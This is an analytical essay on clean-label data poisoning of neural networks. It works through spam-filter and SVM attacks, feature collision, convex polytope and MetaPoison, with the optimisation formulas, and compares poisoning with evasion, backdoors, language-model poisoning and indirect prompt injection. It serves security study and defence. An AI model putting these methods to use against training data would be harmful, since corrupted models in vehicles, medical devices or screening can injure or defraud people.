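# Data poisoning as a distinct security threat to deep learning in vehicles, medical devices, cameras and finance

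## How a network learns from examples, and where the examples come from

In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters the examples a machine-learning model learns from so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. In clean-label poisoning, every poisoned example looks ordinary to a person and has the label an honest expert would give it. Some researchers therefore argue that poisoning is harder to detect than many other attacks. The worry is greatest for cars, medical devices and other uses where errors injure people or cost them money.

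Much of the claim in its present form comes from Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), who argued in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* that correct labels make the attack difficult to detect and let the attacker succeed without inside access to the data. *MetaPoison* (2020) introduced a stronger clean-label attack and calls such attacks "insidiously hard to detect". Oprea, Singhal and Vassilev (2022), two of them at the US standards institute NIST, wanted more study of machine learning's security before anyone deploys it in critical settings. Herd (2020), in *$3.1M Award Aims to Prevent Attacks on AI Security Measures*, reported that the US defence research agency DARPA was funding a University of Maryland team under Tom Goldstein, a co-author of *Poison Frogs*, to protect systems that monitor markets, drive cars and identify faces. The concern now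 extends to language models. Mirjalili (2025), in *What is AI poisoning?*, reports a finding by the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and the AI company Anthropic that as few as 250 malicious files among millions can poison a language model.

### Training and testing

A network can be trained to tell photographs of dogs from photographs of fish, a task that Shafahi and colleagues used. Each training example pairs an image, which the computer stores as a grid of brightness values, with a label, "dog" or "fish". The network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Its layers transform the brightness values, step by step, into a probability for each class.

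Training adjusts the parameters until the probabilities agree with the labels. A loss function turns the disagreement into a single number. For classification a common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label, which comes to about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1. The training program then computes the gradient of the loss, which tells it, for every parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter rose a little. It moves each parameter a small step the other way:

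θ(new) = θ(old) − η · ∇L

θ stands for the parameters, ∇L for the gradient of the loss over a batch of examples, and η for the step size. The program repeats this update for each batch, usually going through the whole training set many times; Shafahi and colleagues made 100 passes. An example that the network already classifies correctly and confidently contributes almost nothing to the gradient, while one that it gets badly wrong contributes a lot. A single odd example can therefore change the parameters more than its share of the data would suggest.

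Training adjusts a network's parameters to fit whatever pattern lowers the loss, whether or not that pattern is the reason a label is right. TechTalks' *What is machine learning data poisoning?* describes a skin-cancer detector that treated ruler marks as a sign of melanoma because most of its pictures of malignant lesions happened to include a ruler. The misleading pattern in that case was accidental, but a poisoner plants one deliberately.

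Developers test whether a network's learning carries over to new inputs by holding out part of their labelled data and measuring accuracy on it after training. The dog-and-fish network, trained on 900 images of each class, correctly classified 99.5% of 1,099 held-out images. This score is an average over the test images, so one wrong answer lowers it by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and an error on an image outside the test set does not affect it. For this reason, Zhu (2019) argues in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* that overall performance cannot reveal an attack aimed at one particular input.

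### Feature space and the decision boundary

All the layers before the last one turn an image into a list of numbers that makes the final decision easy. The set of all possible lists is called the feature space. In InceptionV3, the image network that Shafahi and colleagues reused to tell dogs from fish, the list has 2,048 entries.

If the list had only two numbers, the feature space could be drawn as a map, with each photograph plotted as a point. In a well-trained network, the dogs cluster on one side of the map and the fish on the other. The last layer draws a straight line between the clusters, called the decision boundary, and labels everything on one side "dog". With 2,048 numbers, the space has 2,048 dimensions and the boundary is a flat surface instead of a line, but the rule is just as simple. The layer multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and labels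 the photograph "dog" if the total is above zero. Training the last layer shifts and turns the boundary until as many points as possible are on the correct side.

Two photographs that look the same to a person can be far apart in feature space, because the network's earlier layers place each photograph according to patterns they have learned to measure, some of which people cannot see. For example, one of two seemingly identical pictures of a dog may be placed among pictures of fish. Clean-label poisoning depends on this mismatch between how a picture looks and where the network places it.

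### Transfer learning and training from scratch

A team that trains a network from scratch starts every layer at random values and needs a lot of data, because the network has to learn everything from edges and textures upwards. Transfer learning avoids most of this work by starting from a network that somebody else has trained on a large general collection, such as the photographs in ImageNet. The team may keep the earlier layers as they are and train only a new last layer, or adjust the whole network to the new task. Shafahi and colleagues describe retraining the last layer alone as common in industry where data are limited, and TechTalks gives the cost of developing and training a model as another reason to use a finished one. Teams often start from the same few public models. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, note that ImageNet models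 ship with standard software libraries and that most transfer learning begins from reference models of this kind, so an attacker has a fair chance of guessing which one a victim uses.

A small data set can have fewer examples than the last layer has weights, and the layer can then fit every example exactly, including a poisoned one. In the dog-and-fish experiment, Shafahi and colleagues froze every other layer and trained the last layer's 2,048 weights on 1,801 examples, one of them poisoned. They attribute their success rate on this task to the surplus of weights, and they warn that transfer learning does not generally give an attacker such good results.

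Papers use training terms differently, which makes it easy to read too much into a result. Shafahi and colleagues also ran what they call end-to-end training, in which every layer changes, but their network started from pretrained weights, so this is still transfer learning in the sense used here. *MetaPoison* claims the first successful clean-label attack on deep networks that start from random weights. The survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) uses "fine-tuning" to mean changing only the final classifier, although many engineers use the word for adjusting the whole network. It also describes customers who hand the entire training job to an outside firm. These customers can test the finished model but may never learn which data went into it.

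### Safety-critical uses and the supply of data

Engineers call a system safety-critical when its failure can kill or injure someone. Software that brakes a car or sets an insulin dose qualifies. An error in a building's face-recognition gate is primarily a security breach, and an error in a credit model costs people money. Writers on poisoning do not always distinguish these kinds of failure. Shafahi and colleagues refer to "high stakes, security-critical applications" and Oprea and colleagues to "critical settings", and much of the early evidence comes from spam filters, whose failures injure nobody. The distinction matters here because the people who build these systems get their data in different ways.

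Ordinary computer security uses firewalls and passwords to keep outsiders away, but Goldblum and colleagues observe that the makers of data sets often let outsiders contribute. Automated programs collect images and text from anonymous web pages. Chatbots and spam filters learn from what users send them. In federated learning, phones and other devices each train on their own data and send updates to a central server, whose operator never sees the examples. The University of Maryland's *Poison Frogs! Targeted Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018), a plain-language companion to the paper, adds malware databases and smart cameras. It also gives the hypothetical example of a company that asks its employees for photographs to set up face recognition at the door, and one employee hands in a poisoned picture. Carmakers record video from their vehicles on the road, and developers of medical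 software obtain scans and records from hospitals. Cinà and colleagues point out that many organisations lack the time and money to gather and label their own data, so they use sources they cannot vouch for.

Labels often come from a different source than the examples themselves. Contractors draw boxes around pedestrians, clinicians mark tumours, and users report spam. Sometimes software supplies the labels, as when a malware detector learns from the verdicts of other companies' antivirus products. The person who supplies an example therefore often has no control over its label, which is an obstacle for attacks that need false labels but not for clean-label attacks.

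Safety-critical systems may draw on open sources less than this suggests. In The Economist's *Digital poisons* (2023), Alina Oprea, a computer scientist at Northeastern University and first author of the 2022 warning about critical settings, says that developers usually train such systems on closed data sets curated and labelled by human workers, and that poisoned data would be noticed there. A closed data set does limit who can contribute to it, but the workers might not notice clean-label poisons, which are designed to pass that kind of inspection.

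### The first attacks on training data, 2006 to 2012

Cinà and colleagues trace the first poisoning attacks to 2006, in work on computer security. A spam filter from two years later shows the principle with very little mathematics. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, a filter with over 700,000 downloads. SpamBayes scores each word by comparing how often it turns up in spam and in legitimate mail:

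score = (s/S) / (s/S + h/H)

S and H are the numbers of spam and legitimate messages in the training set, and s and h are the numbers of each that contain the word. Suppose the set has 5,000 of each kind, and "invoice" appears in 10 spam messages and 190 legitimate ones. Its score is 0.05, which suggests legitimate mail. If an attacker adds 101 spam messages that all contain "invoice", the score rises to 0.36. The attack messages in the experiment contained entire dictionaries, so they raised the scores of a huge number of ordinary words together. When the attacker controlled about 1% of the training messages, the most damaging realistic version of the attack, which took its words from Usenet newsgroups, made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail.

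An attack like that is hard to overlook because users lose mail and stop trusting the filter. The messages are also long, and 204 of them, 2% of the total, contained more than six times as many words as the original training set. Nelson and colleagues devised a defence, Reject On Negative Impact, which trains a small filter with and without each new message and discards the message if accuracy drops sharply. In a preliminary trial it caught every dictionary message and discarded no ordinary spam.

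In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012), Biggio, Nelson and Laskov attacked another widely used kind of classifier, which places its boundary to leave the widest possible gap between two classes. The classifier learned to tell apart two handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1, from 100 training images. They took an image of one digit, labelled it as the other, and altered its pixels step by step in whatever direction most increased the error on a separate set of images. This is the gradient method of training run in reverse. In the runs they illustrate, that one image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%.

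Nelson and colleagues also tried a focused attack on the spam filter, in which the attacker wants to block one particular legitimate message, such as a rival's bid for a contract, and sends spam containing words that the message is likely to use. They added 300 such messages to an inbox of 5,000. When the attacker could guess 30% of the words, the attack changed how the filter classified 60% of the targets, though there were only 20 targets in the trial. Reject On Negative Impact could not distinguish these messages from ordinary spam, because the harm fell on a future email that was not in the data. Shafahi and colleagues later described the classical attacks as degrading accuracy indiscriminately and being easy to detect as a result, which fits the digit experiment and the dictionary messages but not this attack. Cinà and colleagues date targeted poisoning to 2017, but this earlier attack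 on a simple word-counting filter already had a chosen target, and its labels were correct because the attack messages really were spam.

Biggio and colleagues' attack on support vector machines relied on a false label. They conceded that an attacker cannot count on one where trusted people assign the labels, and they left the search for poisoned examples that still do damage when honestly labelled to future work. Researchers took up that problem for deep networks in 2017 and 2018.

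## The argument that poisoning is a distinct threat

Shafahi and colleagues argued that poisoning gives attackers a way to attack systems whose inputs they cannot control. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) similarly argues to officials and engineers concerned with national security that an attacker who can influence what a model learns does not need to break into its code or network. The argument has five premises.

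1. Outsiders can get examples into the data sets on which developers train their models.
2. An example can have the correct label and still mislead the model.
3. Human review, accuracy tests and automated screening do not reliably reveal such examples or the fault they cause.
4. The fault then acts on inputs that nobody has altered, and it lasts until the developers retrain the model.
5. In safety-critical uses, the fault can do serious harm before anything else catches it.

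If all five claims hold, poisoning needs safeguards beyond those developers already use against other attacks and ordinary mistakes. Hershkovitz, for example, wants government agencies to require checks on the origin of data when a data set is first put together, instead of waiting until a model is ready for use.

The conclusion holds only if existing safeguards miss poisoning, but poisoning need not be common or worse than other attacks. Each premise rules out one way those safeguards could stop it. If outsiders could not reach the data, the usual controls on employees and suppliers would be enough. If accuracy tests caught the fault, normal quality control would too. If the fault appeared only on altered inputs, developers could rely on the checks they already need against such inputs.

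All five premises also have to hold for the same system. An experiment on a public collection of small photographs can support the premise about correct labels, and the ease of posting a picture on the web can support the premise about outsiders. Together they do not show that anyone could poison a particular car's software.

### Poisoning compared with other attacks and errors

NIST (2025) classifies attacks on machine learning partly by what the attacker controls. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input to a trained model until the model gets it wrong, without changing the training data. The change may be too small for a person to notice, or it may be visible but look harmless. NIST's examples include black and white stickers on a road sign and printed spectacle frames that make a face-recognition system mistake the wearer for someone else.

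Poisoning is much easier when the attacker controls the labels. Shafahi and colleagues point out that such an attacker can put the target (the input the model is supposed to get wrong later) into the training set under the wrong label, and the network will memorise it. This is still data poisoning, but it is not clean-label poisoning. Anyone who compares the picture with its label can see that the label is wrong, but can't tell from this whether it was an attack or an annotator's mistake.

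A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a small patch, an object or a phrase. In the first published backdoor attack, from 2017, researchers added a patch to some training images and changed their labels to a class they chose. The trained network then assigned any image with the patch to that class. NIST describes backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the input at the time of use.

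Writers do not always use "backdoor" in this sense. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl et al., 2020) describes its attack as in effect a backdoor triggered by one specific image, although nobody adds anything to that image. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum et al., 2021) uses the clearer word "triggerless" for such attacks.

Tampering with a model's weights, which NIST calls model poisoning, bypasses the training examples. The attacker might publish an altered pre-trained network for others to build on, or join a federated learning system and send the central server an altered update. Either attack can work with clean training data, so inspecting the data won't reveal it.

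Bias can also arise without an attacker, as in the skin-cancer detector that relied on rulers. NIST cites work showing that nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a naturally occurring feature of the data without further assumptions about the attack. A developer who finds a misleading pattern may therefore never learn whether someone put it there. In practice, poisoning differs because an attacker can choose a target that the developer's tests are unlikely to include. An accidental error isn't designed to avoid those tests, so a broad enough test may well reveal it.

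| Attack or error | What the attacker must control | When | What a defender could inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-label poisoning without a trigger | Some training examples, but not their labels | Before or during training | The training data, their origin and the finished model; the input at the time of use is genuine |
| Poisoning with false labels | Some training examples and their labels | Before or during training | The same, plus the mismatch between example and label |
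| Backdoor planted through data | Some training examples, and later the input | Before or during training, and again at the time of use | The training data, the model, and any input that contains the trigger |
| Evasion attack | The input | At the time of use | The input |
| Tampering with weights | The model file, or updates to it | During training or at any point in the supply chain | The model, its supplier and its updates; the training data may be clean |
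| Honest bias | Nothing, as there is no attacker | While developers collect and label data | The training data, and error rates for different kinds of input |

### Faults that act on unaltered inputs

Of the five premises, the fourth most clearly distinguishes poisoning from evasion. Shafahi and colleagues illustrate it with face recognition at a staffed security desk. Someone who wants the system to mistake her for another person could try the printed spectacle frames, but the group notes that security staff can ask people to take off hats and sunglasses. If she has poisoned the training data instead, she can show the camera her bare face, and the guard sees nothing unusual.

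The same group describes a case where evasion is even less useful. An attacker wants airport security to flag an innocent traveller. The traveller does not know about the plan and so will not wear a disguise, and the attacker cannot edit the airport camera's picture. An attacker who wants a spam filter to block a rival's bid has the same problem. Shafahi and colleagues consider poisoning the more worrying threat because it lets an attacker influence how a model classifies inputs she cannot control.

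Geiping and colleagues imagine a security system that classifies images of luggage. An attacker wants it to classify one particular bag as safe and can modify only a small part of the training set, usually under 1% in their formal version. She changes those images so slightly that they pass a cursory inspection when a person checks the whole training set, and they get their correct labels. The developers train the system, test it on held-out data as usual and put it into service. It appears to work well, but it classifies the attacker's bag as safe.

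The luggage case is a weaker argument for poisoning as a separate threat than the innocent traveller is. The attacker owns the bag, so she could also try evasion by changing how it looks to the scanner. The benefit of poisoning is that staff who search the outside of the bag find no sign of tampering. Where no staff are present, even that benefit disappears, and an attacker who can hold a mask up to the camera does not need to poison the training data. NIST reports that in the second half of 2020 the identity service ID.me, which several US states used to check benefit claims, recorded more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks with masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people.

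Both scenarios also depend on the attack working on new pictures of the same face or bag. In Geiping and colleagues' mathematics, the target is a specific image that the attacker selects in advance. But a camera at a desk takes a new photograph each time, with different light and a different expression, and a bag can go through a scanner at any angle. An attack that works on the chosen image might fail on the next picture, so supporting the scenarios also requires evidence from new pictures.

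Backdoors are a clear exception to the premise, because they need a trigger in the input. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge this and consider it a shortcoming that backdoors share with evasion attacks. The exception matters less when the trigger is something people ordinarily wear. NIST mentions researchers who poisoned face-recognition systems with sunglasses and earrings as triggers, and a guard who objects to sunglasses may well ignore earrings. With a backdoor, the attacker also doesn't have to choose a target in advance. In an example from Schwarzschild and colleagues, a vision system fails to identify anyone with a certain symbol printed on their shirt. But a backdoor is of little use against the innocent traveller unless someone can put the trigger on her without her noticing.

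Retraining a model on the same data can bring the fault back, so the other half of the premise, that the fault lasts until developers retrain the model, is in one respect too optimistic. Geiping and colleagues designed their poisoned images to work on new networks whose random starting values the attacker never sees, so a developer who starts again with the same images may get another compromised model. To remove the fault reliably, the developer has to leave out the poisoned examples, which requires knowing which they are or having an older, clean copy of the data.

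Further training on clean data may weaken the fault without removing it. In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) used 500 altered pictures to poison Stable Diffusion 2, a model that generates images from written prompts, so that a prompt for one thing produced an image of another. They then trained the model further on randomly chosen clean pictures. The attack weakened, but it still succeeded 84% of the time after 200,000 clean pictures.

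That figure is less alarming than it sounds, because few of the clean pictures would have been related to the poisoned word. Even "dog" occurred with only about 0.1% of the images in a large public data set that Shan and colleagues examined. At that rate, only about 200 of the 200,000 pictures would be related to dogs. A medical classifier might recover much faster if its developers update it with thousands of new scans of the relevant disease.

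Evidence on whether backdoors persist is also mixed. According to NIST, models in federated learning lose most backdoors once the compromised devices stop taking part regularly. But researchers have designed some backdoors to survive retraining of the last few layers on clean data, and have found that others, planted in pre-trained models, can persist through fine-tuning and safety training. Updates can also introduce poisoned data. In the real incidents that NIST lists, which involved a chatbot, a spam filter and a malware classifier, the attackers relied on the systems' continual learning from new data.

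More accurately, a fault planted without a trigger acts on unaltered inputs and can last until developers train without the poisoned examples or add enough relevant clean data to outweigh them. This claim is narrower than the original premise but still distinguishes poisoning from evasion, where checking the input is a possible defence.

### Borderline cases

Schwarzschild and colleagues tested two backdoor methods that use only correct labels. In one, the attacker alters pictures of a class to make them hard for a network to recognise, then adds a small patch. The network learns to rely on the patch because the rest of the picture is of little help. In the other, the attacker slightly alters training pictures so that the network places them near patched pictures in feature space. The patch never appears in the training pictures, only in those the attacker later uses to trigger the backdoor.

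Both methods count as clean-label poisoning and as backdoors, since the first term describes the labels and the second describes how the fault appears. They support the premise about correct labels but are exceptions to the one about unaltered inputs. To count as clean-label, a picture must still match its label after the attacker has altered it. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that some attacks published as clean-label distort pictures badly, in one case making a cat unrecognisable. An honest expert would not label that picture "cat", so it falls outside the definition.

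Nightshade, a tool built by Shan and colleagues, is a less comfortable case because the person who uses it may be protecting her own work. An artist runs her pictures through it before posting them online. The tool might alter a picture of a dog too slightly for people to notice, but enough that an image generator's internal features for it resemble those of a cat. The caption still correctly says "dog". If a company trains a model on enough of these pictures, the model starts to draw cats when users ask for dogs. In the tests, about 100 pictures were enough to corrupt a model's output for a single concept. Shan and colleagues offer the tool as a deterrent to companies that ignore artists' requests not to use their work, and they report 250,000 downloads in the first five days.

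This is still data poisoning, because the definition does not depend on the artist's motive or on who owns the pictures. A definition that did would be hard to defend, because the developer would have to look for the same alterations whatever the motive. But "attacker" is an awkward word for someone whose pictures a company took without asking. Shan and colleagues point out that detection would not defeat her either, because a company that found and removed the altered pictures would be doing what she originally asked.

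Nightshade also only partly supports the wider argument. It shows that outsiders can alter captioned pictures that developers then collect, and that a picture with an accurate caption can still be unsafe to train on. But the resulting fault is easy to notice, because any user who asks for a dog can see that the model has produced a cat. A poisoner who wants one bag to pass a scanner needs a fault that nobody else will encounter.

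The third case involves no training. Many chatbots answer a question by first searching a collection of documents or web pages and adding what they find to the language model's input. Someone who plants a false document in that collection can change the answer without changing the model's parameters. NIST therefore distinguishes control over such documents from control over training data, and classifies attacks that depend on the former as indirect prompt injection. Hershkovitz's summary includes the manipulation of "upstream knowledge repositories" in data poisoning, but his chapter on definitions confines poisoning to the training phase.

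The narrower use is better because the remedies differ. If an operator deletes a false document, the next answer will no longer draw on it, but deleting a poisoned picture does not change a model that has already trained on it. Attackers can use the same web page for both attacks, though. Hershkovitz describes the Pravda network, a Russian-linked operation that places manipulated content in open sources, including some language editions of Wikipedia. A chatbot may retrieve that content to answer a question, and a developer may later collect it to train a new model.

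### Hard to detect, and harder than what?

Writers on poisoning often conflate the claim that it is hard to detect with the claim that it is harder to detect than many other attacks. To support the first claim, which concerns poisoning alone, researchers must name the detection method they tested and report how many poisoned examples it missed and how many clean ones it wrongly flagged. A filter that flags 10% of clean examples would flag about 100,000 in a data set of a million, and few developers could review them all. Researchers must also show that the poisoned examples still mislead the model, because an alteration too faint to do so would escape detection but do no harm.

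The claim is false for attacks that degrade a model's overall performance, like the dictionary messages sent to SpamBayes. It is most plausible for attacks on a few chosen inputs, which NIST calls "notoriously challenging to defend against".

Testing the comparative claim requires a second attack with a similar aim, and a defender with the same resources and the same rate of false alarms against both. Shan and colleagues came close to this when they compared two kinds of poisoning. They used a filter that scores how well a picture fits its caption, and set it to flag 10% of clean pairs. It caught 89% of poisoned pairs with openly false captions but only 47% of Nightshade's. This is good evidence that correct captions helped Nightshade get past that filter, but it does not compare poisoning with evasion.

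Evasion is also hard to detect. NIST reports that researchers bypassed ten methods for detecting altered inputs, and cites a later result that detecting such inputs is as difficult as building a model that is not fooled by them. Poisoning may be easier to detect because a defender can examine stored training data for months and return to it with better tools, whereas a car has a fraction of a second to judge a road sign. But it could also be harder, since the poisoned examples may be a few among millions and the defender does not know which input they are meant to affect.

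Evasion often leaves better evidence than poisoning. NIST describes how researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 that attackers had altered, mostly with simple methods such as cropping or blurring. In a targeted poisoning attack, the input is genuine, so a similar search would find nothing wrong with it, and investigators would have to trace the error back to the training set.

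Schwarzschild and colleagues cite a survey in which 28 organisations were more afraid of poisoning than of other attacks on machine learning. The survey measured concern, and the organisations may fear poisoning as much for its consequences as for its stealth. To find out whether poisoning is harder to detect than evasion, researchers would have to use each attack to try to make the same system give the same wrong answer, and count how often a defender with a fixed budget noticed each one before it did harm.

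## How a correctly labelled example can mislead a network

Training on a mislabelled picture teaches a network the wrong label for it, but a correctly labelled picture can mislead the network only by changing how it treats some other picture. By 2021 researchers had published several ways to do this. The early ones work best when the developer reuses most of a network that the attacker knows. Later ones also work on networks trained from random starting values, though they usually need many more altered pictures.

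### Feature collision

Suppose an attacker wants a finished network to call one particular photograph of a fish a dog. In the method that Shafahi and colleagues published in 2018, she starts with an ordinary photograph of a dog, the base example. She then searches for a picture that people still see as that dog but that the network places next to the fish in feature space. Because the two pictures collide there, the method is known as feature collision. The poisoned picture p is

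p = argmin ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

Here t is the target (the fish), b is the base example (the dog) and x is any candidate picture. The function f turns a picture into its list of feature-space numbers. The double bars with the small 2 mean the sum of the squared differences between two lists. "Argmin" means the x that makes the whole expression smallest.

The term ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² is small when the network places the candidate near the fish. The term ‖x − b‖² is small when the candidate's pixels are close to the dog's, so keeping it small makes the picture look like a dog, and an honest expert will label the picture "dog". β sets the balance between the two terms. The search could return the fish itself if β were zero. If β were very large, it would return the dog almost unchanged, and the network would still place it among the dogs.

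Useful pictures exist between these extremes because a tiny change in pixels can cause a large change in features. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) measured this difference in an earlier attack on the same network. In pixel space, the altered pictures moved less than 1% of the average distance between a training picture and the centre of its class. In feature space, they moved about as far as the corresponding average distance.

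When the developer trains on the poisoned picture, which is labelled "dog", the network at first places it among the fish. The loss on it is high, so the gradient is large. If only the last layer can change, training can correct the error only by moving the decision boundary until the poisoned picture is on the dog side. The real fish beside it, which is not in the training data, ends up on the dog side too.

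### A worked case with two numbers

A two-dimensional example shows how the boundary moves. Suppose class A has one training example at (−2, 0) and class B has one at (2, 0). A classifier that leaves the widest possible gap between the classes puts its boundary halfway between them, on the line x = 0. The target, at (1, 1.9), is to the right of this line, so the classifier correctly labels it B.

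The attacker adds a poisoned example at (1, 2), which people honestly label A. The classifier must now leave the widest gap between the B example at (2, 0) and the segment joining the two A examples. The point on that segment nearest to the B example is about (0.77, 1.85). The new boundary passes halfway between these two points, at right angles to the line connecting them. Its equation is 2x − 3y = 0, and the classifier assigns a point to A when 2x − 3y is negative.

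| Point | What it is | Value of x (old boundary) | Value of 2x − 3y (new boundary) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−2, 0) | Clean A example | −2, so A | −4, so A |
| (2, 0) | Clean B example | 2, so B | 4, so B |
| (1, 2) | Poisoned example, labelled A | 1, so B | −4, so A |
| (1, 1.9) | Target, really B | 1, so B | −3.7, so A |
| (1.5, 0.5) | Another B | 1.5, so B | 1.5, so B |
| (−1, −1) | Another A | −1, so A | 1, so B |

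The classifier gets all three training examples right, so the developer sees no sign of a problem in the training results. The target has changed class although nobody altered it. The B at (1.5, 0.5) is unaffected, but the A at (−1, −1) has also changed class, because tilting a line moves both of its ends. A boundary in thousands of dimensions can turn in many more directions, so it can shift to include one extra point with much less effect on how other points are classified.

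### One poisoned picture among 1,801

Shafahi and colleagues tested feature collision on their dog-and-fish network, with one poisoned picture among the 1,801 used to retrain its last layer. They ran the experiment once for each of the 1,099 test pictures, using that picture as the target. Every attack succeeded, and the network's median confidence in the wrong answer was 99.6%. Test accuracy fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points, or about two pictures, one of which may be the target. The boundary between the two classes turned by 23 degrees on average, mostly during the first pass through the training data.

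Koh and Liang had earlier attacked the same task using influence functions, a statistical tool that estimates how a small change to one training example would affect the loss on a chosen test example. They used these estimates to decide how to adjust the pixels of existing training pictures. By altering one training picture for each target, they changed the network's answer on 335 (57%) of the 591 test pictures it had originally got right. With two altered pictures they changed 77%, and with ten they changed all but one.

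The gap between 57% and 100% may be partly due to the different limits the two experiments set on changes to an image. Koh and Liang allowed only changes so small that rounding pixel values to the 256 levels of an ordinary 8-bit image file would erase them, so an attacker who followed that rule could not deliver the poison in such a file. Shafahi and colleagues allowed larger changes. In one version, they let each pixel change by up to 2 levels, which they understood to be Koh and Liang's limit, and again succeeded every time.

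The perfect score also depends on the small training set. The last layer had 2,048 weights for 1,801 examples, so it could fit both the poisoned picture and the clean ones. With 20,000 pictures, the examples would far outnumber the weights, and training might leave the poisoned picture misclassified. Koh and Liang also expected their attack to become harder as the training set grew.

Adding classes helps the attacker because each class adds its own weights to the last layer. When Shafahi and colleagues added a class of 900 cat images, the last layer had 6,144 weights for about 2,700 training examples, and the attack succeeded on all 100 targets they tried.

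Koh and Liang also tried to alter one training picture so that the network would misclassify several pictures of the same subject, using 30 photographs of the first author's dog in various poses and places. The alteration made the network misclassify 16 of the 30. But they had designed it using those same photographs, so the result does not show how well it would work on new photographs of the dog.

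### When the attacker does not know the network

To use feature collision, an attacker must know exactly how the developer's network computes its features. A poisoned dog picture that collides with the fish in one network may be far from it in another, because the two networks compute different features from the same pictures. Zhu also found that the attack can fail even when the poisoned picture is close to the target.

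In the two-number case, for example, if the target moves to (3, 1.9) and the poisoned example stays at (1, 2), the poisoned example becomes the nearest training example to the target, at a distance of 2.0. The clean B example is 2.15 away. But 2x − 3y is 0.3 at the target, so the classifier still calls it B and the attack fails.

If the attacker adds a second poisoned A example at (5, 1.8), the target is exactly halfway between the two poisoned examples. Any straight boundary that puts both of them on the A side must put the target there as well. Zhu proved that every linear classifier that gives a set of poisoned examples one label will give the target the same label if, and only if, the target lies inside the shape whose corners are the poisoned examples. That shape is called a convex polytope, so the method is called the convex polytope attack.

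The polytope gives the attacker some margin for error, because the target only has to fall somewhere inside the shape when an unfamiliar network rearranges the points. Zhu used 18 substitute networks to design five poisoned pictures of ships, then added them to the 500 pictures on which a developer would retrain the last layer, aiming to have a particular frog classified as a ship. Feature collision never succeeded more than half the time on any of the eight kinds of network tested, two of which were absent from the substitutes. The polytope attack succeeded close to or more than half the time on most of the eight.

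### When every layer changes

A single poisoned picture stops working when the developer retrains the whole network. Shafahi and colleagues tried to make a small network classify an airplane as a frog. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. Before retraining, the poisoned frog and the target airplane overlapped in feature space, as planned. Retraining changed the earlier layers so that the network placed the poisoned frog among the other frogs and left the airplane among the airplanes. The decision boundary hardly moved.

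The attack had exploited a flaw in the earlier layers, which treated a faint pattern in a picture of a frog as a sign of an airplane. Training on the picture with the label "frog" allowed those layers to correct the flaw. Shafahi and colleagues compare this to adversarial training, a defence in which developers deliberately train a network on altered pictures with correct labels so that it learns to resist the alterations.

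To overcome this, the group made about 50 poisoned pictures from different base examples and blended a faint copy of the target into each at up to 30% opacity. The network could not easily find features that separated the target from all 50. It moved the target in feature space along with the poisoned pictures, while the decision boundary turned by only a fraction of a degree. With 50 poisoned dog pictures, the attack made the network classify a chosen bird as a dog in about 60% of trials.

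That result came from 30 trials for each number of poisoned pictures, on a network that classified only 74.5% of ordinary test pictures correctly. For airplanes, the attack's success rate was 53% with randomly chosen targets and 70% with targets the network classified with the least confidence. The attack needed blending, varied base examples and feature collision together. Blending also makes the alterations larger, which could make them easier for a human reviewer to notice.

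Zhu had a similar problem with the polytope attack, which almost never worked on fully retrained networks when it used only the last layer's features. Surrounding the target at several layers raised the success rate above 60% on networks of the same kinds as the substitutes, but the attack still transferred poorly to GoogLeNet, an older image network. In all these experiments the developer began with a trained network. If training starts from random values instead, the attacker has no established feature space to work in.

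### Poisoning as a two-level problem

An attacker who wants to poison a network trained from scratch would ideally choose her pictures by their effect at the end of training. Written out, she wants the set of poisoned pictures P that solves

minimise L(t, wrong label; θ*), where θ* minimises L(clean data and P, correct labels; θ)

The expression on the right is the developer's ordinary training, which produces the parameters θ*. The one on the left is the attacker's aim, a trained network with a low loss on the target when the loss is computed using the wrong label. This is a bilevel problem because one minimisation contains another.

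To calculate the best poisoned pictures directly, the attacker would have to work out how every pixel in them affects the result of a training run that may take 100,000 steps. Biggio and colleagues could do this calculation for their support vector machine in 2012. For deep networks it takes far too much computation, and errors build up with each step. According to *MetaPoison*, researchers who tried a version of the calculation in 2017 concluded that neural networks resisted poisoning better than other learning methods did.

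*MetaPoison* takes a partly trained network, trains it for only two more ordinary steps on data that include the poisoned pictures, and measures the loss on the target under the wrong label. It then traces that loss back through both steps to the poisoned pixels and adjusts the pixels to reduce the loss. Pictures fitted to one network at one moment do not work on others, so the method averages over 24 networks at different stages of training and regularly restarts them from new random values. The resulting pictures should nudge a network towards the wrong answer whenever they come up in training.

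The attack altered 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures. Each pixel could change by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels (written ε = 8), and colours could also shift slightly. On networks trained from scratch, 40% to 90% of attacks succeeded, depending on the network and the pair of classes. Feature collision never succeeded on these networks. When the developer started from a trained network instead, about 25 altered pictures were enough for a 100% success rate, even though the target was not blended into them.

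The poisoned pictures in that fine-tuning test did not collide with the target in feature space, or even lie among pictures of the target's class, yet the target still crossed the decision boundary. Correctly labelled pictures can therefore mislead a network without a feature collision, and a defender who looks only for collisions would miss such pictures.

*MetaPoison* also worked on Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that trains a network on a customer's pictures, though less often than on laboratory networks. With 0.5% of the pictures altered, just over 15% of attacks succeeded. This is a better test of an attacker's prospects than the laboratory networks, because the attacker could not see the network's design or training settings.

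### Gradient matching

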